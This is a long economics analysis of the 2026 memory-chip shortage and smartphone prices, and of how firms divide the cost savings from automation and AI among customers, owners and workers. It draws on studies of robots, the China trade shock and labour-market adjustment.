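Some firms may be stockpiling again. In October, IDC reported that some makers had raised their production plans despite weak sales because they expected parts to be scarcer in 2027. Between August and December, IDC raised its 2026 shipment forecast by roughly 35 million phones and cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million. Early production would explain part of both changes, since IDC counts a phone as shipped when it enters distribution, even if it is still unsold.

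Long supply contracts protected the largest companies. Apple and Samsung could secure memory 12 to 24 months ahead, according to IDC. But a contract guarantees supply more reliably than it guarantees a low price. MacRumors' *DRAM Shortage Will Cause 'Seismic Shift' in Smartphone Market* cited a report in February that Apple was paying Samsung twice as much as before for the memory in the iPhone 17. A phone maker that reserves chips in a shortage also makes it harder for its rivals to get any, whereas an importer that moves its orders from China to Vietnam does not raise the duty its rivals pay.

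Other makers put less memory in their phones. IDC gives the example of a phone that would have had 12 gigabytes of working memory and 256 of storage a year earlier, and now has 8 and 128 at the same price. Average prices understate the increase because buyers get less for their money.

Many makers stopped selling their cheapest models. Makers sold 173 million phones under $100 in 2025. Shipments of these phones in the second quarter of 2026 were almost 60 percent lower than a year earlier, and IDC expects the decline to speed up.

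In February, MacRumors reported that Apple was expected to be an exception and absorb the higher cost in the short term, since it had more profit to work with. It did so for a while, but by autumn it had raised prices too. *애플, 가격 인상에 영업익 10%↑* (박, 2026), published by a Korean news site, reported that Apple raised the price of the iPhone 17 by $100 when it launched the iPhone 18 Pro, and also raised some MacBook prices. John Ternus, Apple's chief executive, said that existing stocks and cheaper non-memory parts had also softened the increase.

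Apple's gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of making and delivering products and services, fell from 50.1 percent in the June quarter to 47.9 percent in the September quarter. *Apple outpaces sales expectations* (Herrera, 2026) reports that tariff refunds added about two points to the first figure and one point to the second. Without the refunds, the margin fell from about 48.1 to 46.9 percent, compared with 47.2 percent a year earlier. Apple had therefore given up very little of its percentage margin by September, and its operating profit had grown 9.9 percent over the year.

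Apple expects a margin of 45 to 46 percent for the December quarter, without the help of a refund. Snell (2026), in *He admit it!*, attributes the whole drop to memory, but Apple's finance chief said the cost of running its new Siri assistant would also affect the margin.

Huawei came closest to absorbing the higher memory costs. IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026) reports that it kept or lowered the prices of its new models and began selling entry-level phones with its own operating system. In the third quarter, its shipments in China grew by 17.3 percent while the Chinese market shrank by 15.4 percent. Honor's and vivo's shipments each fell by about a quarter. A firm that can afford to hold its prices while rivals raise theirs can gain customers.

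### How much of the 29 percent is a price rise

The average price of a phone rises when the same phone costs more, but also when cheap phones disappear, just as the lamp importer's average price fell when it switched to cheaper lamps. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) makes this point about IDC's figures. IDC does not publish how much each effect contributes, but its other numbers allow a rough estimate.

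Makers shipped about 1.267 billion phones in 2025, at an average of $455. IDC expects 1.09 billion in 2026, 177 million fewer. It also counted 173 million phones sold below $100 in 2025, more than 360 million below $150 and 533 million below $200. If phones under $100 sold for about $75 on average, those between $100 and $150 for about $125, and those between $150 and $200 for about $175, the average phone under $200 cost about $125.

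If all 177 million missing phones were of this kind and no other phone changed in price, the average would rise from $455 to $509, or 12 percent. IDC expects an average of $586, so the loss of cheap phones accounts for up to $54 of the $131 increase, about two-fifths. The other $77 is a 15 percent rise on $509.

Part of that 15 percent increase comes from buyers moving to more expensive models, not from higher prices for the same phones. IDC's August figures imply that Apple will ship about 6 million folding iPhones in 2026, at more than $2,550 each. If every buyer would otherwise have bought a $1,000 phone, these sales alone add about $9 to the worldwide average. But some of the missing phones cost more than $200, so losing them would have raised the average less, leaving more of the increase to higher prices.

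A like-for-like price rise of 10 to 15 percent in 2026 therefore looks plausible. That is roughly a third to a half of the headline figure, but still more than the rise in IDC's pessimistic scenario, which was for the average price and so included any change in the mix of phones sold. It is also near the bottom of the 10 to 30 percent increases that IDC now expects from the major brands.

By the same method, the loss of cheap phones accounts for a larger share of the price increase over two years. IDC expects the average price to reach $682 in 2027 and makers to ship 314 million fewer phones than in 2025. Removing that many $125 phones from the 2025 total would raise the average to $564, which would account for about half of the forecast increase.

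### Why the buffers were too small

American sellers absorbed about half of the dollar cost of the 2025 tariffs for the first three months, and little or none by the seventh month. Phone makers faced a larger cost increase and had less profit to absorb it. The 25 percent tariff added $25 to the cost of the hypothetical lamp, which sold for $150, whereas memory added $59 to the cost of a phone that sold for the same price. The lamp importer earned $20 a lamp, four times the phone maker's profit on each phone.

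Delaying purchases did not help phone makers much either. An importer that used existing stock for six months in 2025 saved money during that time, then paid the same duty as everyone else. But memory prices kept climbing, so a phone maker that ran out of stock in early 2026 had to buy at a much higher price than when the rise began.

Most importantly, phone makers had few alternative suppliers. Importers facing tariffs could buy from countries with lower rates or use the North American trade agreement, but the three biggest memory makers were all shifting to data-centre chips for the same reason. In February, IDC thought smaller Chinese suppliers might provide some relief, but not enough to change the course of the shortage.

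Much of the harm fell on people who did not buy a phone, and the average price leaves them out. In May, IDC expected shipments in 2026 to fall by 23 percent in the Middle East and Africa and by 6.3 percent in North America. It expected buyers with little money to keep their old phones, buy used ones, or in some countries go back to phones without apps. Dropping a cheap model protects the maker from a loss, but it leaves a customer with $90 to spend worse off than a customer who pays $100 more for an iPhone.

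Forecasters who were too optimistic for a year may now be too pessimistic. For 2027, IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 12.6 percent, while Counterpoint expects a fall of only 6 percent. GeekRadar reports that TrendForce, another research firm, thinks older kinds of memory could start getting cheaper in 2027, partly because phone makers are cutting production. Cheaper memory alone would not bring back the cheapest phones, since makers would still have to order parts and persuade shops to stock the phones. IDC expects phones under $100 to remain unprofitable even after the shortage eases in 2028, because it does not expect memory to return to its 2025 price.

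## Who gains from a cost saving: prices, demand and jobs after automation

When tariffs or scarce memory chips raise a firm's costs, the firm can protect its customers by leaving prices unchanged and earning less. But if it leaves prices unchanged after automation lowers its costs, it keeps the saving as profit. Customers then have no new reason to buy more, and those extra sales could have kept some of the firm's staff in work.

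The firm could also use the saving to raise wages. How many jobs survive automation therefore depends partly on how firms divide the saving among customers, owners and workers.

### From a cost saving to a number of jobs

Suppose the accounting firm spends $1,000 a year on each client, $600 of it on staff, and charges $1,250. AI cuts the staff time each client needs by 20 percent. If the AI costs nothing, the firm saves $120 per client, or 12 percent of its costs. Four quantities determine what happens to jobs:

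- d, the fall in labour needed per unit of output, here 20 percent
- λ (lambda), labour's share of the cost of a unit, here 0.6
- ρ (rho), the pass-through from the cost of a unit to the firm's selling price, here meaning the percentage fall in price for each 1 percent fall in cost
- ε (epsilon), the demand elasticity, meaning the percentage rise in sales for each 1 percent fall in price

The cost of a unit falls by λd, so the price falls by ρλd and sales rise by ερλd. Each unit needs d less labour. Employment changes by roughly the rise in sales minus the fall in labour per unit:

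change in employment ≈ ερλd – d = d(ρελ – 1)

| Pass-through (ρ) | Elasticity (ε) | Fee per client | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1,100 | +12% | –8% |
| 0.5 | 1 | $1,175 | +6% | –14% |
| 0 | any | $1,250 | 0% | –20% |
| 0.5 | 2 | $1,175 | +12% | –8% |
| 1 | 2 | $1,100 | +24% | +4% |

Employment grows only if ρελ is greater than 1. When labour is 60 percent of costs, the elasticity of demand has to exceed 1.67 with full pass-through, or 3.33 if the firm passes on only half the saving. This rule is an approximation that works best for small changes. With a constant elasticity, the exact changes in employment for the first, second and last rows are –9.1, –14.9 and +3.3 percent.

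Without competition, the accounting firm would not cut its fee in any of these cases. At $1,250 it now earns $370 per client, or $37,000 from 100 clients. At $1,100 it earns $220 per client, and even with 24 percent more clients its profit is about $27,000. Competition pushes the fee down. If only one firm in town has the software, it can undercut the others slightly and keep most of the saving. Once its rivals have the software too, any firm that still charges $1,250 loses clients.

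AI may also change pass-through. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, argues that AI could alter how easily firms change their prices and how closely they follow their competitors. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate the size or direction of the effect.

### What the rule leaves out

If the AI software costs the accounting firm $50 per client, the firm saves only $70, or 7 percent. With full pass-through and an elasticity of 1, sales then rise by 7 percent instead of 12, and employment falls by 13 percent instead of 8. If the software costs as much as the labour it replaces, the firm has no saving to pass on, and employment falls by the full 20 percent.

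New tasks reduce the loss of staff hours. If the firm starts selling monthly cash-flow forecasts, and these require work equal to 5 percent of its original staff hours, the loss shrinks from 8 to 3 percent.

The rule also leaves out what other firms do, although the elasticity depends heavily on it. If one accounting firm cuts its fee by 12 percent and the others do not, clients will switch to it. With an elasticity of 4, the rule gives 28 percent more jobs at that firm. If every firm in town makes the same cut, clients have no reason to switch, and local businesses may buy only a little more bookkeeping. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same technology and pass-through reduce employment by 14 percent at every firm.

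Money that clients save on bookkeeping, or that owners keep as profit, can also create jobs outside accounting, which the rule does not count. Clients might spend it on advertising, and an owner might extend her house.

### What factories did with the savings

The best evidence on how firms divide such savings comes from manufacturing. *Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. It separated the effect of robots from other causes of growth by using differences in how well robots suited each industry's tasks. Robots added about 0.37 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or roughly 5 percent over the whole period, and lowered output prices. They did not significantly reduce total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it fell.

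Customers therefore received at least part of the saving. The estimates are less reliable than they look, because a few manufacturing industries account for most of the growth in robots. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, warned of pitfalls in such industry-level data. Comparing car making with an industry that has almost no robots can pick up many differences besides the robots.

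French records cover more of the steps from buying machines to changes in prices, profits and pay. *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) covers French manufacturing from 1995 to 2017. As with the German factories, a boom could explain both the new machines and the hiring, so the economists looked for purchases with an outside cause. French firms tend to stay with the same foreign suppliers, and those that imported machines for 15 years kept the same main supplier for 13 of them, on average. When a supplier started selling much more to other European countries, the economists inferred that its machines had become better or cheaper, which made its existing French customers more likely to invest. They then compared those customers with French firms in the same broad industry that had other suppliers.

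| Effect of 10% more machinery | On the firm that invests | On its whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +3.7% | +9.3% |
| Sales revenue | +3.7% | +8% to +10% |
| Profits | +8% to +11% | +17% to +19%, very imprecise |
| Hourly wages | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Producer prices | – | –1.1% to –2.0% |

The price figures in the last row are simple correlations, because the method based on suppliers was too imprecise to measure prices directly. Customs records support them, since firms' export prices also fell in the four years after a large investment.

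Customers and owners both gained. At the firms that invested, profits grew more than twice as fast as sales, so the firms kept part of the saving, though some of the extra profit may only have repaid the cost of the machines. Workers gained because employment rose, including in unskilled industrial jobs, but their hourly pay did not change. Firms both created and cut more jobs after investing, so some jobs disappeared even though the total rose.

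Employment rose because buyers responded strongly to lower prices. Aghion and colleagues calculated that when an industry's prices fell by 1.8 percent, its revenue rose by 9.3 percent, so the quantity it sold rose by about 11 percent, an elasticity of 6.25. Such a high elasticity makes sense for French tyres competing with German tyres, because buyers can easily switch between them. But buyers rarely replace tyres with glass, however cheap glass becomes, and estimates of the elasticity between whole industries are close to 1. At an elasticity of 1, the rule always gives a job loss, even with full pass-through, because labour is only part of a firm's costs.

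Aghion and colleagues found that in French industries with above-average import competition, 10 percent more machinery was associated with 4 percent more jobs between 1996 and 2017. In industries with less import competition, the increase in jobs was 1.7 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Individual firms that invested grew by similar amounts in both groups. The most likely explanation is that these firms took sales from foreign competitors in the first group and from domestic competitors in the second.

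### Robot buyers and their rivals

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, measured how much business French manufacturers took from competitors by adopting robots. They followed 55,390 firms from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 bought robots, but these were mostly large firms and together employed a fifth of the manufacturing workforce.

Hours worked grew about 11 percent more at firms that bought robots than at similar firms in the same industry and area that did not. A firm's employment fell by 2.5 percent for each 10-point increase in robot adoption among its competitors, which the economists measured by how much the firms' products overlapped. Together, these effects meant that robot adoption at the average rate in the sample was associated with a 3.2 percent fall in industry employment. Growth at the adopters added 0.7 percent, and losses at their competitors subtracted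 3.9 percent.

Even the adopters' growth may not be due to robots, because Acemoglu and colleagues had no outside influence on robot purchases, comparable to the foreign suppliers, that they could use to isolate the effect of robots.

Little of the saving reached workers. Adopters' value added per hour, meaning sales minus the cost of purchased materials and services, rose by 9.5 percent, while their hourly pay rose by 0.9 percent, about a tenth as much. Pay usually rises by about a third as much as productivity after other productivity gains, such as a new patent. The rise in pay disappeared when the economists gave larger firms more weight. Prices fell among the adopters that exported, so foreign customers received some of the saving.

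The two French studies reach opposite results for whole industries. Aghion and colleagues found that machinery raised employment, while Acemoglu and colleagues found that robots lowered it. The machinery in the first study includes conveyor belts and machine tools, which far outnumber robots, and a machine tool may replace less labour per euro spent. Aghion and colleagues also counted jobs at firms that opened during the period. When they counted only firms that existed throughout, the gain fell from 9.3 percent to between 5 and 6 percent.

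### Why studies of firms and regions point in different directions

In the United States, researchers have found job losses by comparing places instead of firms. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. They calculated each zone's exposure to robots by combining advances in robotics in each industry with the zone's mix of industries. Before 1990, the zones that later became most exposed had followed similar trends to the others, which suggests that they were not already declining for other reasons.

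*Robots and jobs*, a WITA column on an earlier version of the work, reported that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of local people with a job by 0.37 percentage points and local wages by 0.73 percent. Like the county comparisons for tariffs, those figures leave out effects that reach every place, such as the extra spending that cheaper cars make possible. In the column, Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between zones to add such gains back, which made the losses only a little smaller. In the published version of *Robots and Jobs* (2020), one more robot per thousand workers lowers employment by 0.2 points and wages by 0.42 percent. According to MIT Sloan, that amounted to about 400,000 jobs nationwide.

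Studies of firms and studies of regions measure automation's effects on different groups. A firm study includes the gains of the firm that automates, even those made at its rivals' expense. A regional study also includes local rivals that lose sales and shops that lose business when factory workers lose their pay, but it leaves out customers and rivals elsewhere.

Leaving out jobs lost abroad can also make automation look better than it is. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital*, found that French commuting zones with more investment in machinery had higher employment and wages, the opposite of the American result. If the factories there won orders from Italy or Germany, some of the lost jobs were abroad, where French data would not show them. American manufacturers sell more of their output at home, so more of their gains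 come at the expense of other American firms. Aghion and colleagues suggest this partly explains the different results, though France and the United States differ in many other ways, and the American study isolated robots from other kinds of machinery.

Evidence from Japan fits the explanation based on scale. In *Robots and Employment*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022) found that between 1978 and 2017 cheaper robots led Japanese industries to buy more of them, produce more and employ more people.

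The right demand elasticity for a forecast depends on whose jobs the forecast covers. It is high for one firm that adopts ahead of its rivals, may be around 6 for a national industry that competes with foreign producers, and may be near 1 for an industry whose firms all adopt at once and sell only at home. Using the single firm's elasticity to forecast national employment turns a predicted job loss into a predicted gain.

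### Prices in the industries that use AI most

The earliest official figures on AI and prices come from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, sorted 61 private industries by how much AI they reported using in Census surveys and treated the top quarter as AI-intensive. Before 2022, annual price growth in those industries was 1.0 percentage point lower than in the others. In 2022 and 2023 it was 3.3 points lower, a statistically significant widening of 2.3 points.

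Highfill and Samuels also split each industry's price growth into the contributions of its inputs, and treated whatever was left as productivity. Their averages give the following breakdown, in percentage points a year:

| | AI-intensive, before 2022 | AI-intensive, 2022–23 | Other industries, before 2022 | Other industries, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Capital, including profit | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
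| Energy, materials and services | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Productivity | –0.8 | –2.0 | –0.5 | +0.4 |
| **Price growth** | **1.2** | **2.3** | **2.2** | **5.6** |

In the AI-intensive industries, productivity growth lowered prices by 2.0 points a year, while higher payments to owners of capital raised them by 2.2. Based on these figures, owners seem to have kept a large part of the savings. Labour's share of revenue also fell by 1.1 points a year more than elsewhere, and capital's share rose by 0.8 points more. But the difference between AI-intensive and other industries in how much capital added to prices is estimated too imprecisely to rule out chance.

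Productivity in the other industries had been growing by about 0.5 percent a year and then shrank by 0.4 percent. That drop accounts for roughly two-fifths of the widening in the productivity gap between the two groups. AI is an unlikely cause of the drop, and the disruption and inflation that followed the pandemic are more plausible causes.

The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. ChatGPT was not available for most of 2022, so chatbots cannot have caused slower price growth in those months. Labour costs are about 35 percent of revenue in the AI-intensive industries. To lower prices by 2.3 percent through labour savings alone, these industries would have needed to cut labour per unit of output by more than 6 percent a year and pass on the whole saving. Yet most executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than two years later said AI had not changed their firm's productivity.

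The AI-intensive group also contains only 11 industries, and the averages weight small and large industries equally, so the 2.3 points do not measure AI's effect on inflation. Highfill and Samuels say they have not shown that AI caused the difference. They raise the possibility that firms are temporarily holding down pay to cover the cost of AI, in which case the lower labour costs would not last.

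### Firms that adopted AI before chatbots

*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* covers AI adoption by US firms from 2010 to 2023, mostly before generative AI. Like the study based on French firms' suppliers, it looks at firms for which adopting AI became easier for reasons unrelated to their sales. These firms had long recruited from universities that later began to produce many AI graduates. Their revenue, profits and employment then grew faster.

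AI replaced work within firms. When an occupation's tasks became one standard deviation more exposed to the AI its employer used, the occupation's share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5 percent over five years. Workers who could move to less exposed tasks offset part of this loss, and growth at the adopting firms offset most of the rest. Across the economy, the share of employment in the best-paid and most exposed jobs rose slightly.

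This is the demand response, but the gains have the same weakness as those of the French robot buyers. Kitchen and serving staff lost employment share, even though AI barely affected their work, because their employers seldom adopted AI and grew more slowly. The study measures only shares, so it cannot show how many of the adopters' added jobs were new to the economy and how many came from other firms. Rising profit also does not show how much of the saving customers received.

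### Law firms that charge more

Cheaper legal work has not meant lower fees at the top of the American legal market. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, report that revenue at the 100 highest-earning US law firms rose 13 percent in 2025. Hours billed at 50 of those firms rose by 0.1 percent, and hourly rates by about 9 percent. (The three researchers work for micro1, a company that produces tests of legal AI, but these figures come from the trade press and Thomson Reuters.)

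In one model, AI at cheaper firms leads expensive firms to raise their prices. Suppose an expensive law firm's costs are $500 an hour, and it does equal amounts of high-stakes lawsuits and routine contracts. Each $10 increase in its hourly rate reduces its lawsuit work by 2 percent and its contract work by 5 percent. If it charges everyone the same rate, its most profitable rate is about $786. Cheaper firms then use AI to win contract work, until contracts are a third of the expensive firm's work. Its remaining clients care less about price on average, so its most profitable rate rises to about $833, even though it has less work.

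The result assumes that the work that leaves is more sensitive to price than the work that stays, and that the top firm's own use of AI doesn't change. If the top firm adopts AI too, its costs fall and it has a reason to charge less for contracts. Its average rate can also rise without any price change if its lower-priced work leaves, just as the average phone price rises when cheap models disappear.

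Some evidence fits the model. Hours at midsize law firms grew by roughly 5 percent in the second half of 2025. Firms with lower revenue per lawyer also use AI more, according to surveys of their junior lawyers. But clients were already moving routine work to cheaper firms before generative AI, and hours in patent and tax law were falling before 2022. Zhang and colleagues found no systematic sign that hours fell faster in the specialties where AI performs best, and they do not claim that AI caused the rise in rates.

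An hourly rate is also a poor measure of whether clients pay less. If AI cuts a contract from ten hours to eight while the rate rises from $1,000 to $1,093, the client's bill falls from $10,000 to $8,744. Calculating pass-through requires the price of the whole job, which these figures do not include.

### Customers who do the work themselves

Customers can also take the saving without waiting for a firm to cut its price. Since ChatGPT's release, more Americans have represented themselves in federal civil courts. For nearly two decades, 9.5 to 12.1 percent of cases not brought by prisoners involved someone without a lawyer, but in the 2025 fiscal year the share was 16.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts, where people rarely have lawyers anyway. The share rose by 6.6 percentage points more in the non-prisoner cases, or 5.7 points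 after allowing for an earlier trend.

The increase was largest in cases that require a long written complaint, such as civil rights cases, and small in other cases. This is consistent with AI being the cause, because chatbots make drafting easier. The increase does not show that people are better off, and there is evidence that judges dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often.

A seller is worse off when customers do the work themselves than when they demand a discount. Demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent on online job platforms in the studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed. A freelancer who cut her price would still be competing with software that costs almost nothing.

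Lawyers have not suffered the same loss. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of self-represented cases rose by 86 percent and the number with lawyers on both sides rose by 21 percent. Some of the new cases probably come from people who would otherwise have dropped the matter. Household spending on legal services, adjusted for inflation, was 12 percent above its 2010s trend in 2025. It was already 9 percent above in 2022, so most of the increase came before chatbots could have had any effect.

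## Whether the tariff comparison carries over to AI

An argument that runs from the 2025 tariffs to AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Forecasts of the damage from the tariffs were too high.
2. They were too high because firms adjusted.
3. Firms can adjust to AI in the same ways.
4. So forecasts of the damage from AI are too high as well.

The first premise holds for several prominent forecasts from April 2025. The second is only partly true. Importers paid about half the announced tariff, but much of the gap came from government exemptions, and within about seven months sellers were passing on the costs they had at first absorbed. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted premise, that AI forecasters ignore how firms adjust. Some do, but Goldman's ratio already includes firms' responses to earlier technologies, and Korinek and colleagues model several of them.

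The third premise is the least certain. Firms try to avoid a tariff, but they want the savings that AI offers. MIT's *The gains will be substantial* quotes the economist David Autor, who says American firms experienced an earlier surge of Chinese imports as "a pure negative competitive shock". He expects AI to appeal more to firms and perhaps disrupt workers more. AI also differs from a tariff in how fast it arrives, how often it recurs, how widely it applies and how easily it can be reversed.

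### Speed

Suppose AI displaces 100,000 bookkeepers, and colleges and employers can move 10,000 a year into new jobs. If the losses are spread over ten years, nobody waits long. If all 100,000 lose their jobs within two years, 80,000 will still be waiting at the end of the second year, and the last of them will wait eight more years.

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, builds a model on this idea. In the model, AI eventually takes over 35 percent of all work, and firms have already adopted a tenth of that. The rest displaces 31.5 percent of the workforce whether adoption is slow or fast. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level in the slow case and 4.4 years in the fast case.

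Displaced workers either find a job in a part of the economy that AI does not affect, or leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability benefits or retiring. The number who find a job each year is

M = Z(1 – e^(–1.26U/Z))

where U is the number of people waiting and Z is the most that the system can handle in a year. The 1.26 comes from US training records and means that a worker with no queue ahead needs about ten months. In the main calculation, Z is 2.625 percent of the workforce. With 100 million workers, the formula gives:

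| People waiting | New jobs found per year | Average wait at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 12 months |
| 5 million | 2.4 million | 25 months |
| 10 million | 2.6 million | 46 months |

Longer waits give displaced workers less reason to keep looking for work, and when many of them move at once, pay falls in the jobs they move to. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 percent in the slow case to 26 percent in the fast one. In a workforce of 100 million, the number who leave rises from 2.5 million to 8.2 million.

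Faster adoption also brings the productivity gains sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that fast adoption is worth its costs only if full adoption raises output per worker by at least 12 percent, or 7.2 percent after counting the value of free time to people who stop working. Estimates based on OECD work put the gain at about 4 to 9 percent, which is below the first threshold and may or may not reach the second.

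A worker displaced at the peak lengthens the queue for everyone else, which costs them about 1.3 years of average earnings in total. The employer pays none of that, so no single firm has a reason to do this calculation.

These results depend heavily on the system's capacity, which nobody has measured. Levy Yeyati sets it equal to peak yearly displacement in the slow case. Doubling it lowers the threshold from 7.2 percent to 3.4 percent. The amount of automation matters about as much. If AI takes over 25 percent of work instead of 35 percent, the threshold falls to 3.8 percent, and at 45 percent it rises to 9.9 percent.

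The model also leaves out most of what firms do to soften a shock, such as shrinking by attrition or finding staff other work, because in it every automated task displaces a worker. If AI displaces 9 percent of workers, as Goldman expects, displacement would peak at 2.25 percent of the workforce a year even on the fast path, below the peak in Levy Yeyati's slow case. Speed is therefore a serious problem mainly if total displacement is also much larger than Goldman expects.

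### Repetition

A 25 percent tariff raises the cost of a $100 lamp to $125, and the importer adjusts to a cost that stays there. But AI models keep improving, so a firm that has finished adjusting to one may soon have to start again.

Stockpiles and profit margins help little against a shock that keeps growing, because a firm can use them up only once. Attrition can keep helping, because some people quit every year. Suppose 7 percent of an accounting company's 1,000 employees leave each year. If better AI means the company needs 5 percent fewer employees each year, it never has to lay anyone off, though it hires only 20 people in the first year instead of 70. If the company needs 10 percent fewer each year, it lays off 30 people in the first year and 27 in the second.

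Repeated disruption also makes it riskier to pay for a move. The lamp importer could justify spending $90,000 to switch to a Vietnamese factory because the savings would cover the cost in six months. A bookkeeper who spends $30,000 in fees and lost pay to train for a job that pays $10,000 more a year needs three years in that job to break even. If AI takes it over after two, she would have been better off not training.

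The labor market can absorb repeated shocks more easily when they hit different occupations at different times. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) expects a long series of staggered changes, some of them rapid, over years and probably decades. In that case, workers in occupations that AI has changed could move to ones it has not yet changed.

### Breadth

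A worker who leaves a taxed industry can usually find another that the tariff does not affect. *AI versus the China Shock*, from the US think tank Economic Innovation Group, compares the reach of AI with that of Chinese imports. Between 1991 and 2007, 82 percent of American workers were in industries where those imports did not grow as a share of output, and about 5 percent were in industries where they grew by 15 percentage points or more. By contrast, 27 percent of workers are in occupations where at least half of the tasks are exposed to AI.

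That 27 percent depends on the cutoff. Fewer than 1 percent of workers are in occupations where 90 percent of the tasks are exposed. Nobody knows how much of a job AI must be able to do before the job disappears.

Two similar jobs can also differ in how easily AI could replace them. Jason Furman, who ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to 2017, estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of about 35 did. He thinks junior staff at the National Economic Council, which also advises the White House and hires similar people, are safer because they spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions. An economist could move from analysis to coordination without changing profession, but there may be too few coordination jobs for everyone whose analysis AI can do.

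AI could also help people move into new jobs. In *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'*, Gardels explains Autor's argument that AI will give nurses, designers and other mid-level workers access to knowledge that only doctors and specialists used to have. Some displaced workers could then take jobs that used to require much more training. If he is right, this would ease the scarcity of safe jobs, but only where employers and licensing rules let less qualified people do the work.

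### Reversibility

The Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs about a year after the first ones took effect. Firms that had kept their staff and suppliers in the hope of such a ruling could return to their old way of working. AI models will not lose the abilities they already have, so a firm has little reason to wait for AI to go away, though it might wait for a cheaper or better version.

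Governments can slow the use of AI, though they cannot undo its invention. On October 23, 2026, China's State Council told local governments to be careful about how widely and quickly labour-intensive industries adopt AI. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, writes that the government had not asked for a slowdown this clearly before, but that it still strongly favours spreading the technology.

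### When economists expected smooth adjustment

The surge in Chinese imports, which economists call the China trade shock, was also broad and long enough to test how workers adjust. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 3.1 percent in 1991 to 17.6 percent in 2015. According to *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021), most economists had expected that if furniture factories closed in one town, the workers would move to other industries and regions, and the losses would spread thinly across the country.

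Estimates of the jobs lost to the China shock vary with the years and industries they cover. The Cato Institute's *China Shock* cites an early figure of 982,000 manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* gives 1.5 to 2 million, about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing jobs in those years. The highest commonly cited figure is 2.4 million jobs of all kinds between 1999 and 2011, or about 200,000 a year. American employers cut roughly 30 million jobs in an ordinary year, so the losses were small nationally and did lasting damage because they were concentrated in a few places.

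Chinese competition stopped growing around 2010, but its effects did not fade. Autor and colleagues found that by 2019 it had lowered the share of people working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, more than half of the decline since 2000. It had also lowered the share of people with any job, by about 86 percent as much.

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), a later study that used records on individual workers, found that the places recovered but the people mostly did not. After 2010, exposed areas gained more jobs outside manufacturing than they had lost in it. Most of those jobs went to immigrants and to young adults who had been children when the shock began. Factory workers who switched to other sectors accounted for only 14 percent of the fall in manufacturing employment, according to NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* (2025).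 Exposed workers also became less likely to move away, and 62 percent of the net job growth was in the lowest-paid third of jobs.

### The critics who find gains elsewhere

Comparing areas can show which ones fared worse, but not how many jobs the whole country lost. In their op-ed *The Real Story of the China Shock*, Heckman and Hanming Fang argue that imports moved jobs from the Midwest and South to the coasts and may have slightly raised total employment, because cheaper parts helped other American firms grow.

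*Re-examining the Effects of Trading with China on Local Labor Markets* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2018), the study behind that claim, counts firms that bought Chinese parts as well as those that competed with Chinese goods. Stanford SCCEI's *The Implications of Trade with China on U.S. Labor and Wages* reports the study's result as a net gain of 1.27 percent a year. Other studies also count exports. The economist Michael Strain summarizes one such estimate in National Review's *Learning the Right Lessons from the "China Shock"* (2024). In that estimate, import competition eliminated 533,000 jobs between 1999 and 2011, and exports added 411,000. Over the longer period from 1991, the net effect was a gain of 379,000 jobs.

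In *The China Shock Revisited* (2024), Bloom, Handley and colleagues compare areas, as Autor does, and find that new service jobs made up for the lost factory jobs on average. The gains were large in areas with many graduates and small in the less educated factory towns of the Midwest and South. They classify industries differently, measure imports against the size of the domestic market, and start in 1997 instead of 2000, but do not call the other choices wrong.

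Bloom and colleagues also found that about 40 percent of the manufacturing losses came from plants that stayed open but switched to work such as research, management or wholesale. So firms adjusted well, and in doing so cut factory jobs. Heckman agrees that many displaced workers suffered. The dispute is mainly about the national total, and a national gain would not have helped a furniture worker who stayed in the area.

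In this case economists expected too much adjustment, whereas in April 2025 they expected too little, so their forecasts are not always too gloomy.

### Which lessons apply to AI

The Economic Innovation Group thinks AI will be easier to absorb than Chinese imports were, because it affects different people and places. Most workers in the industries hit hardest by imports had no education beyond high school, while most of the 27 percent of workers exposed to AI have a degree. Low-paid factory workers in industries exposed to imports lost about 1.2 years' pay over 16 years, but the best-paid third lost almost nothing.

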